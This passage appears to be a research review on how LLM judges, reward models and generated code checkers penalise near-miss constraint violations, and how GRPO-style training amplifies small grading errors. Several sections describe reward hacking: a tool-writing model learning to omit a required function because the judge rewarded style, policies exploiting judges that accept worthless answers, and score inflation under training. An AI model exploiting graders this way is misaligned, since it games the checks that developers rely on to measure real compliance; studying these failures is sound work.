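One tested remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that puts 70 percent on a 9 and 30 percent on an 8 gives 8.7, so a small deduction can show up even when the most likely rating stays the same. This method produced some of the best correlations with human and GPT-4 ratings. But it mixes the judge's uncertainty with its estimate of quality, since an even split between 10 and 4 gives the same score as complete confidence in a 7.

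Newer judges still give many answers the same score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5, and it gave the top mark in 78.9 percent of 2,284 cases. Many of those answers may have deserved it. More worryingly, when they changed the scale to 0 to 10 and converted both sets of scores to percentages, scores moved by more than 10 points for 20 percent of the responses to IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with explicit constraints. Rounding to whole marks can't produce a shift that large, though ordinary variation between runs may account for some of it.

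The judge most often gave 7.0 on an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, apparently because 7.0 is a round number. That converts to 80 percent, so a response could lose a fifth of its score without violating any constraint. Telling the judge to give a fully correct answer the maximum reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

A small deduction can disappear when a judge's scores cluster together, and they don't always cluster at the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges rated most mathematical solutions close to 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that some judges gave few high scores to essays. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36.3 percent of the reference ratings, but at most 9.3 percent of the ratings that one group of five judges gave for any trait.

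### Noticing an error and weighing it

A judge can describe a fault correctly and still deduct too little for it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an automatic auditor on packages of research material with planted flaws. For one type of flaw, the auditor flagged 22 of 23 cases as critical, but the scores stayed above the level the rubric prescribed. The paper recommends that language models list their findings and that a program calculate the verdict from them.

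*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes two cases in which an LLM judge misjudged the severity of a fault. In one, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. In the other, a contract review, a judge failed an AI agent that had flagged an unlawful 36-month term because the agent had not flagged a stray semicolon in the same clause. These are single cases from a field report, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

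In a larger sample from school mathematics, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 handwritten exam answers against step-by-step rubrics (*RealMath-Eval*). The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by two points or more on 26.3 percent of answers. A second human marker checked 50 of the answers and never differed from the first by that much. Mao and colleagues also examined 64 large disagreements between Gemini 3 Pro and the human marks. The most common cause, in 26 cases, was a difference over how severe an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit that the rubric didn't allow.

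In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors more tightly by changing one character in a Chinese image description so that it gave the wrong age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. Then 25 students and several language models rated the descriptions from 0 to 100. The table shows the estimated average scores when the raters saw the picture. A lower score means they considered the error worse.

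| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.2 | 36.7 | 25.4 |
| Clothing colour | 32.7 | 47.9 | 28.8 |
| Age | 52.8 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| Clothing type | 53.4 | 58.8 | 34.6 |

Each of the four errors changed a single character, but people's scores for them spanned 28 points, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how serious the violation is. People scored a wrong colour 20 points below a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored it slightly higher. Doubao, a ByteDance model, came closer to the human order, but its scores spanned only 14 points. These models are now old, and the human order isn't fixed, since an earlier study found colour errors to be the worst.

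Judges often rank errors by severity roughly correctly but misjudge how much worse one error is than another. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) used language models to rate factual errors from 0 to 4, and three people rated 519 of the same answers. The item-by-item rank correlation between the judge and each person was 0.77 to 0.80. But the judges separated the most severe errors less clearly than people did, and an audit found that 33.5 percent of their ratings of 2, a moderate error, were too high.

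Judges' error counts can also rise more slowly than experts' counts. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most combinations of judge and prompt counted too many errors when experts had found fewer than six, and too few when experts had found more. A score that deducts a fixed amount per error would then be too low for reports with few errors and too high for reports with many.

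The gaps between a judge's scores can also be too large. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs, each with a raw and an improved version. The two largely agreed on the ranking, but the judge's gap between raw and improved versions was 2.8 times the human's. With only one human rater, it is unclear whose gap was more accurate, but the rank correlation alone would not have shown the disagreement.

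Some penalties start only after a threshold. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), spelling errors noticeably changed an essay-scoring system's scores only when they affected more than 30 percent of characters. This was desirable because the system was not supposed to score spelling. But if a scorer treated a word limit the same way, outputs that narrowly missed the limit would not be penalized.

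### Strict judges and steep judges

Judges also differ in how strict they are overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reflect these differences in strictness.

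A judge that gives lower scores overall does not necessarily penalise violations more heavily. Suppose a judge's score is *a* + *bq*, where *q* is the quality of the response, *a* is the judge's offset and *b* is its slope. A violation that lowers quality by *d* then lowers the score from *a* + *bq* to *a* + *b*(*q* − *d*). The penalty is *bd*, which does not depend on the offset. A judge that scores every response 189 points too low still deducts the right amount for an extra word if its slope is 1, while a generous judge with a slope of 0.5 deducts half of what it should.

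The offset doesn't cancel out when different judges score the two responses. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. If a developer upgraded the judge between two rounds of testing, a better response in the second round could easily score lower than a worse one from the first.

Kruthof's study of research proposals shows both effects with constraints. GPT-5.4 was a stricter judge than Claude Opus 4.6 by about half a point out of 4, but their estimates of how much adherence fell under pressure differed by at most 0.18 points for each model that wrote proposals. The difference in strictness mattered much more when Kruthof counted every score below 4 as non-compliant. Of the proposals that GPT-5.4 wrote under pressure, 7.9 percent then failed with Opus as judge and 42.1 percent with GPT-5.4 as judge. Most scores were 3 or 4, so a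 small difference in strictness changed whether many proposals passed.

Slopes are harder to measure. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below, which suggests a slope well under 1. Part of that pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human marks include some that their marker happened to score too low, and any second marker would tend to score those higher. A check on four sets of English essays, each with two human raters, avoided this problem. The slope was clearly below 1 in two sets, about 1 in the third and above 1 in the fourth, so a judge's slope on one task may not hold on another.

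It is even less safe to apply the rate at which penalties grow in essay scoring to word limits. Essay quality has no agreed unit and a judge forms an impression of the whole text, whereas words can be counted exactly and the prompt may tell the judge to treat any excess as a failure. The studies of essays, proofs and image descriptions show that a judge's ranking, strictness and sense of distance can each go wrong separately, but they don't measure how much GPT-5.4 or Claude would deduct for going one word over a 100-word limit.

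### The tests of order and size

When a longer overrun does more harm, an average of yes-or-no verdicts fails the order test even if the judge is accurate, because every overrun gets the same verdict. A three-level scale can pass for responses of 101 and 300 words, but not for two responses that both count as partial. A probability passes only while the judge is unsure. An overall score could pass, and rank correlations from other tasks suggest that judges usually score gross errors below slight ones. However, the scores often cluster or tie, which makes violations of similar size hard to separate.

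The size test also needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from the judge. For the web form that rejects any entry over 100 words, a yes-or-no item correctly deducts the same amount for any overrun. But with five items, an entry that fails only that one still scores 0.8, even though it is worthless to the user. For someone who wants about 100 words for an email, the same 0.2 deduction is far too large for the 101-word response and may be too small for the 300-word one.

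*The Last Human-Written Paper* recommends calculating the score from a list of findings, which would stop a judge from reporting a critical fault and then barely lowering the score. For a word limit, the penalty would be proportionate only if the finding said "one word over" or "200 words over" instead of "too long", and if someone had decided how much each should lower the score.

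## Checking constraints with code

A program counts words the same way every time, so it can tell 100 words from 101, which reward models and LLM judges often cannot do. But each constraint needs its own checker, and users phrase constraints in too many ways for developers to write every checker in advance. Several systems therefore have a language model write the checkers and combine the results with a quality score.

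### RewardAgent step by step

Peng and colleagues built RewardAgent on top of ArmoRM, a reward model that does little better than chance when a response misses only one constraint. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of tides in at most 100 words, without the word "gravity". RewardAgent scores a response in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and decides whether to check constraints, factual claims or both.
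2. The model lists the hard constraints, which here are the word limit and the forbidden word.
3. For each one, it writes a short Python function that returns 1 if a response complies and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The system runs the code. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and writes a new version.
5. The system averages the results and adds the average to ArmoRM's score.

The full formula is:

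*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ · *r*_RM(*x*, *y*) + Σ *w*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, *r*_RM is the reward model's score, and each *a*ᵢ is the result of one kind of check, such as for constraints or facts. The weights λ and *w*ᵢ set how much each part counts, and Peng and colleagues set them all to 1. A response that breaks one of the two constraints loses 0.5. That loss is decisive if the reward model's scores for competing responses differ by 0.1, but hardly matters if they differ by 5, so the weights have to suit the reward model's scale.

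The table shows how often each grader preferred the compliant response on Peng IFBench, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Grader | Three or more missed | Two missed | One missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% |
| RewardAgent with small open models | 70.2% | 63.9% | 67.8% |

Both versions of RewardAgent improved most on the hard subset, where the losing response misses a single constraint. A working checker catches one broken constraint as easily as three. It can't check constraints on tone or content, which the benchmark also includes.

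Peng and colleagues then replaced the constraint checkers with a single step in which GPT-4o mini scored the response directly. Accuracy over all 444 pairs fell from 75.5 to 60.4 percent, below the 63 percent or so that ArmoRM reaches alone. Adding a second model's score therefore didn't help, and the improvement came from running code.

### Combining three scores

RewardAgent writes its checkers when it scores a response. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, instead prepare a rubric and a set of checkers for each prompt before training starts, so every response to that prompt faces the same tests. Each response gets three scores between 0 and 1:

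- The rubric score, *s*_r, is a weighted average of an LLM judge's verdicts on separate criteria, with 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "part" and 0 for "no".
- The overall score, *s*_g, is the judge's rating of the whole response out of 10, divided by 10.
- The code score, *s*_c, is the share of checkers that the response passes.

The reward is:

R = (*s*_r + *s*_c + α*s*_g) / (2 + α)

In the ranking tests, α is 1, which makes the reward a plain average. If a prompt has no checkable constraints, the formula leaves out the code score.

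Weng and colleagues tested combinations of these scores on Precise IF, the part of *RewardBench 2* where only one of four responses satisfies the constraint.

| Scores used | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34.4% | 61.8% |
| Overall and code | 46.6% | 66.4% |
| Rubric and overall | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Rubric, overall and code | 53.8% | 71.0% |

The full combination raised accuracy by 19.4 points for the weaker judge and 9.2 points for the stronger one. Code accounts for about half of the weaker judge's gain but less than a third of the stronger judge's, probably because the stronger judge already catches more violations by reading. The stronger judge's 2.7-point gain from code is small for a test with 160 prompts, although adding code also helped in every other combination.

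In an appendix, Weng and colleagues examine more closely what code changes. They took 100 prompts with 16 responses each, chosen so that the responses to each prompt varied in their checker results. They scored each group of 16 ten times with the code score and ten times without it.

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| A response that meets fewer constraints ranks above one that meets more | 14.8% | 3.1% |
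| The top-ranked response passes every check | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| A response moves between above and below the group's average when rescored | 18.6% | 11.8% |

The last row matters for training because methods such as GRPO reinforce responses that score above their group's average. If the same response scores above that average one time and below it the next, the policy gets contradictory signals.

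These figures may make the code score look better than it is, because the same checkers help set the reward and decide which constraints count as met. Using a checker therefore improves the measured result even if the checker is wrong. On the other hand, the 30.5 percent of cases where the top response fails a check may not all be ranking errors, because some groups may contain no response that passes every check.

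The code score also helped in training. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with only the rubric and overall scores met every constraint on 65.7 percent of the prompts in IFEval, a test of explicit constraints. Adding the code score raised this to 69.2 percent. It also slightly raised the model's score on a writing benchmark, from 58.4 to 59.3, whereas training on checkers alone can make answers much worse.

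### When the response that breaks the limit still wins

When a reward averages check results with a judge's scores, a high quality score can outweigh a failed check. Suppose a prompt sets a 100-word limit. A response with exactly 100 words passes every check, and the judge gives it 0.80 on the rubric and 0.70 overall, so its reward is (0.80 + 1 + 0.70)/3, or 0.83. A better-written response with 101 words fails only the word limit and gets 0.90 on both of the judge's scores. Its reward depends on how many checkers the prompt has.

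| Checkers | Code score of the 101-word response | Its reward | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 100 words |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 100 words |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 101 words |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 101 words |

With *n* checkers, failing one lowers the code score by 1/*n*. The 101-word response leads by 0.10 on the rubric score and 0.20 on the overall quality score. These leads add up to 0.30, so it wins when there are at least four checkers. A 300-word response with the same quality scores would also win.

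The 101-word response may suit someone who wants a short email, but it is useless for a web form that rejects anything over 100 words. The instruction-following prompts that Weng and colleagues used for training average 1.78 checkable constraints, so failing one check usually lowers the score a lot. That may be one reason few wrong rankings remained once they added code checks.

### A judge that praised broken code

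A judge can also reward work that a checker has already rejected. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from an early version of a system that trained a small model to write software tools. Each tool consists of Python code and a description that names the function other programs should call. If the code doesn't contain that function, the tool can't work, and a checker gives it zero.

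An LLM judge separately scored the quality of the code. It was told to favour descriptive names and well-divided functions, but not that the named function had to exist. The judge gave high marks for clarity whether or not the function was there. When the function was missing, the system halved the judge's score instead of setting it to zero. In Tam and colleagues' example, a broken tool gets 0 from the checker and 0.4 from the judge. The judge's score has a weight of 0.5, so the tool still earns 0.2.

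Between the fifth and sixth steps of training, the share of tools that failed the structural checks rose from 2.6 to 23.9 percent. Tam and colleagues attribute the rise to an indirect effect of the mismatch between judge and checker. The 0.2 in the example can't explain it, because tools that failed the check never reached the judge. According to Tam and colleagues, the judge instead rewarded working tools that split their code into several functions, and the model adopted this style to the point of leaving out the named function.

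They rewrote the judge's prompt to make it look for the named function first and give an overall quality score of 0 if the function is missing. They also added two scored examples of bad code and changed the halved score to 0. They generally advise setting the judge's score to 0 whenever the checker fails a response.

That rule would stop the 101-word response in the example above from winning. But it would also give that response the same zero as a blank page, and it makes mistakes in the checker more harmful. If a faulty checker rejects a response of exactly 100 words, that response gets zero regardless of its quality score.

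### Errors in generated checkers

Generated checkers can be much more accurate than a judge that only reads. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* tested both on 820 outputs, 429 of which broke their instructions. GPT-4.1 wrongly passed 347 of those 429 when it judged by reading alone. It passed 23 when it wrote code for the constraints that code can test and judged only topic and tone by reading. Much of this improvement came from splitting the instruction into separate constraints, since a version that split the instruction but wrote no code passed 81.

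In all 23 remaining failures, GPT-4.1 changed the output while copying it into the checker, and the checker passed it because the changed text satisfied the instruction. This is especially risky for near misses, because dropping one word is enough to bring a 101-word response within a 100-word limit. Developers can avoid the problem by having the checker read the original text.

The system also rejected 18 outputs that complied. In 12 cases GPT-4.1 misjudged a constraint such as tone, and in four it failed to produce a working checker and fell back on its own wrong judgement. In another case, it added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction.

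Checkers written by a weaker model can make judging less accurate. GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell from 66.6 percent as a plain judge to 37.3 percent with generated checkers. It misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions, often by trying to check meaning with code. If a text had to be about education, for example, it might write a search for the word "education". The same model wrote useful checkers for RewardAgent, perhaps because there it had to extract only hard constraints such as length and format.

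For near misses, the most worrying mistake is an off-by-one error in the checker. If the limit is "at most 100 words", the correct test in Python is `len(response.split()) <= 100`. A model might write `< 100` instead. This code runs without an error and gives the right verdict for 80 words and for 200, but it rejects a response of exactly 100 words. If the limit is "fewer than 100 words", writing `<= 100` wrongly accepts a 100-word response.

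The safeguards in these systems don't address such errors. RewardAgent repairs code only when it crashes. Weng and colleagues try each checker once on a sample response to make sure it runs, and ask for new code if it fails, but they don't test whether its result is correct. A quick test on texts of 99, 100 and 101 words would expose the error, which average accuracy on ordinary responses wouldn't reveal because few of them fall exactly on the limit.

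Human reviewers can catch other mistakes. For *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools under constraints, annotators corrected checkers that a language model had written. One checker for Markdown, a simple formatting language, required a heading, a list and emphasised text, and the annotators changed it to accept any one of them. Another was supposed to test only whether a response was in the JSON data format, but it also counted words, so an overlong response would have lost marks for format as well as length, even if its format was correct.

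*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) automates this kind of correction. A language model receives a set of checkers and examples that they wrongly passed or failed. It looks for loopholes and overly strict rules in the checkers, then writes improved versions. This requires examples with known answers, and it would correct an off-by-one error only if some of those examples are exactly at the limit.

Checkers with fixed, carefully designed rules also make mistakes, such as counting program code as sentences. Vasileva audited the checkers for 30 kinds of constraint and found discrepancies in all but about ten.

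### Judges that write their own code

A developer can give the judge a code interpreter without prescribing when to use it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, found that access alone can make a judge worse. They tested judges on pairs of responses to IFEval prompts, where the judge either rated each response separately or compared the two.

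| Judge | Rating each alone | Comparing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no code | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with code | 34.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to use code | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no code | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the untrained Qwen model's poor results to its weak coding. But only about 5 percent of its code had syntax errors, so code that failed to run can't explain a 23-point drop. Some of the code may have run but tested the wrong thing. Ties could also have lowered the score, since a judge that rates both responses equally hasn't picked the better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, benefited from code without special training.

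Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen judge with reinforcement learning on about 26,000 preference pairs. A correct judgement earned a reward of 1 if the judge followed the output format, its code ran without errors and it called the interpreter no more than three times. Other correct judgements earned 0.1, and wrong ones earned 0. For safety and general chat prompts, the judge received the full reward only if it didn't use code, which taught it to use the interpreter only for questions that need it. On Precise IF, the trained judge scored 58.1 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for the much larger Claude Opus 4.

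In one example, a user wanted a letter entirely in capitals, with the letter "o" at least 40 times. Response A complied, while response B slipped into lower case in a few places, including the word "remember". The trained judge wrote a few lines of code that counted 58 and 60 capital Os in the two responses and found the lower-case text, so it correctly chose A. The ordinary Qwen3-8B counted by reading and got 23 for A and 20 for B, but chose B for having more Os.

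### Strict and loose checks in IFEval

Even with an accurate checker, someone has to specify which text to check. A model might write an answer of exactly 100 words but put "Sure, here it is:" above it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, therefore reports both strict and loose accuracy. It gives each as the share of individual instructions followed and as the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction.

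The strict check tests the response as the model wrote it. The loose check also tests edited versions and passes the response if any version complies. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its version of *IFEval* lists three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. These edits can be used separately or together, which gives eight versions including the original.

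Loose checking is useful when the extra text is harmless. For example, if an essay avoids the letter "j" but ends with a note that mentions the letter, it fails the strict check but passes the loose one, which removes the note. But loose checking can also hide a real failure. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON below a line of introduction, which passes only the loose check. A program that expects only JSON may be unable to read that response.

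A loose check also differs from a tolerance for small violations, because its result depends on where the violation is and only incidentally on its size. Suppose the limit is 100 words and a response has three paragraphs, each a single line of 50 words. The response is 50 words over the limit, but it passes the loose check because removing the last line leaves 100 words. If the same response uses a forbidden word once in its middle paragraph, it fails that constraint under both checks. With a minimum of 100 words, a 99-word response also fails both, since the loose check's edits can't add words.

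Published scores can therefore differ because of the check alone. Weng and colleagues report strict scores on Pyatkin IFBench, while Liquid AI, a company that develops language models, uses the loose check for its own leaderboard on that benchmark. A model may score higher on the leaderboard without following instructions any better.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

When a constraint bans an idea, a checker that misses a paraphrase also weakens the effect of the judge's verdict on the reward. Suppose the press release that must not mention layoffs says "workforce reduction". The judge spots the paraphrase and gives the release an average of 0.55 over its rubric and overall scores, while a compliant release averages 0.80. Both pass the checker, so the three-part average gives them rewards of 0.70 and 0.87, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17. Weng and colleagues reduce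 this risk by allowing checkers only for surface features, such as counts and required strings, and leaving questions of meaning to the judge.

To check whether a response has at most 100 words, the program counts the words, but it discards the count because RewardAgent's instructions require it to return only true or false. In the capital-letters example, the code compares the whole text with an all-capitals copy, and the result is the same whether one letter differs or all of them do.

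More detailed results are useful even when they don't show how far a response missed the constraint. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* reports a small test with nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When the feedback named the violated constraint and explained the failure, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine responses in fewer than five attempts. When the feedback indicated only that the response had failed, three were still wrong after 15 attempts.

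A checker for a word limit could return the number of excess words instead of a pass or fail, and a checker for a forbidden word could return the number of times the word appears. Developers can convert these counts to a pass or fail later.

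## What a model learns when its grader overlooks small violations

When no checker covers a constraint, a judge's mistakes become part of the training signal. If the judge overlooks one extra word, the policy may learn to include it. Developers sometimes give near misses partial credit on purpose, but this section covers unintended scoring errors, only some of which do lasting damage.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

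GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in either direction.

Suppose a prompt sets a 100-word limit, and the judge doesn't detect a one-word overrun but gives a higher score for the extra detail that comes with it. The scores of four responses might then have a mean of 0.605 and a standard deviation of 0.249.

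| Words in response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.78 |
| 101 | 0.82 | 0.215 | 0.86 |
| 140 | 0.60 | −0.005 | −0.02 |
| 300 | 0.20 | −0.405 | −1.63 |

Training strongly discourages the 300-word response and reinforces both short ones, the 101-word response slightly more. At this stage the judge is useful despite its error, because training mostly reduces large overruns. Correcting the error would change little. If the judge scored the 101-word response at 0.77, that response's advantage would still be 0.74, because it is so much better than the two long responses.

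After more training, the policy stops writing responses of 140 or 300 words. Suppose half of its responses now have 100 words and score 0.80, and the other half have 101 words and score 0.82. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The judge's error is still only 0.02, but it now determines the whole update, and training pushes the policy to exceed the limit it was given.

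Each compliant response is penalized more heavily as compliant responses become rarer. If seven responses in a group of eight have 101 words, the compliant one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Once all eight have 101 words, they score the same and every advantage is zero, so nothing moves the policy back toward compliance. If the judge also overlooks a 102nd word and scores the response higher for what it adds, the process can repeat until the overrun is long enough for the judge to detect.

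This drift occurs only if the judge overlooks the violation and also gives higher scores to something that comes with it, such as extra detail, as reward models often do. If the judge gave 0.80 to both kinds of response, the late group would produce no update, so training would not change the mixture.

The division amplifies correct differences as well as wrong ones. If the judge scored 100-word responses 0.80 and 101-word responses 0.77, the late group's advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would remove the near miss. The penalty for a near miss can therefore be tiny and still work, as long as it exceeds any extra credit the judge gives the longer response for other qualities.

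### What changes without the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits it. Without the division, the advantages in the late group are −0.01 and +0.01. A 300-word response in a group like the first one would get −0.405, so it would affect training about 40 times as much as the judge's small error. With the division, the two effects are similar in size.

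Without the division, the policy still drifts towards 101 words, but more slowly relative to everything else it is learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) explains that dividing leaves every sign unchanged but gives more weight to groups whose scores are close together.

A milder remedy is to set a minimum for the divisor. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, used a minimum of 0.05 in one experimental run, because tiny reward differences could otherwise become full-sized updates. This minimum would shrink the late group's advantages from ±1 to ±0.2 but leave the first group's unchanged, since the first group's standard deviation is 0.249.

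Experiments on the division have given mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a Bradley-Terry-style reward model supplied the scores. Such scores are noisy and often close together, so the division turns meaningless differences into large advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar problem in training AI agents. When every attempt at a task fails, a small bonus for something else may be the only difference in reward within the group, and the division scales it up to a full advantage.

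On the other hand, the developer may want the policy to learn a small difference. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools and to use a fixed output format. It used the correct format 76 percent of the time with the division and 0 percent without it, although its accuracy on the tool calls was about the same. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the division made little difference for a 1-billion-parameter model, but that model was trained for only 80 steps.

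The division also limits what a harsh penalty can achieve. If the judge gives the 300-word response −10 instead of 0.20, its advantage falls only from −1.63 to −1.73, while the other three responses get 0.59, 0.59 and 0.55. The 140-word response had an advantage of almost zero and now gets a strong positive one, because the −10 pulls the group's mean far below its score. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that as one score in a group falls without limit, its advantage approaches a fixed negative value and all the others approach the same positive one, including those of responses with violations that the grader missed.

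### The same error in best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection would pick the 101-word response from both the first group and the late one, because it takes the highest-scoring response whether the lead is 0.02 or 0.5.

A developer who adds samples to improve quality will also get more near misses. Suppose half of the drafts have 101 words, one over the limit, and score 0.82, while the rest comply and score 0.80. A system that returns the highest-scoring of four drafts will return an overlong one 94 percent of the time. Even if only 5 percent of the drafts have the extra word, choosing from 16 returns one of them 56 percent of the time.

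*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that selection and training can have similar effects. Zhou (2026) found that training against an LLM judge inflated a model's scores, and that best-of-n selection reproduced the inflation without changing the model. A developer can fix best-of-n selection immediately by replacing the judge, but a trained policy retains the learned behavior until further training removes it.

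### Random errors and systematic ones

A judge that sometimes miscounts in either direction does less harm than one that always overlooks the same overrun. Suppose the 0.02 difference in the late group were random, favouring 100 words in half of the groups and 101 words in the other half. Each update would still be full-sized, but the updates would roughly cancel over many groups.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random grading errors affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, rewarded each program by the share of unit tests it passed, and flipped test results at random. When they flipped all the results for a group of responses at once, average performance late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of error-free training at every error rate tested up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30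 percent. The title claims more than these results support, since the confidence interval at 20 percent includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

The formula for the advantage explains this tolerance. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20 percent of groups, the average push keeps its direction but falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal strength. Flipping individual responses or test results also changes the ranking of responses within a group, and it lowered scores more. For Qwen3 8B, flipping 10 percent of responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and flipping 10 percent of individual test results lowered it to 0.854.

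Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The weaker judge did far more damage than any of the random flips at 10 percent, though these are single runs and don't show what the policy learned to exploit. Plesner and colleagues point out that their random errors do not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

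*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in this kind of training and concluded that the kind of error a grader makes affects the outcome more than how often it errs. Random errors usually just delay learning, although they can lower final accuracy when training time is limited. Wrongly accepted answers can stall training or ruin it if the policy learns to produce them. Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematical tasks, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

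### A checker that accepts close answers

The closest experiment to training with a grader that passes near misses is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. One version of the checker also accepted any answer within 10 percent of the correct one, so 75 would earn the full reward. Other versions randomly accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved exactly in one attempt.

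| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |

The tolerant checker did much more harm than one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. By about the 50th training step, nearly all of the models' wrong answers fell within the tolerance. Almost every response then earned the same reward, whether exact or merely close, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. An LLM judge that lets a response run 10 percent over a word limit could have the same effect, so that training removes only the longer overruns.

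Narrowing the tolerance did not always help. When Egashira and colleagues accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance seems to push the model steadily in one direction. A judge that accepts texts slightly over an exact word count but not slightly under it would be one-sided in the same way.

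Training against the tolerant checker also stalled with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, and performance later declined slightly. When Egashira and colleagues switched to an accurate checker on every tenth step, the models mostly kept improving, though more slowly. This remedy is easy to apply to a word limit, because a program can count the words.

The parallel with word limits is not exact. A sum that is 5 percent off is wrong, but a text that is one word over may be fine for its reader. The tolerant checker also rewarded close and exact answers equally, whereas the judge in the illustration scores the near miss higher, which should be worse than treating them alike.

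### Which errors a policy finds

A grader's weakness can affect training only if the policy sometimes writes responses that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this idea to predict which weaknesses a policy would exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Some of their judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they calculated the exposure of each such pattern:

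exposure = 256 × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

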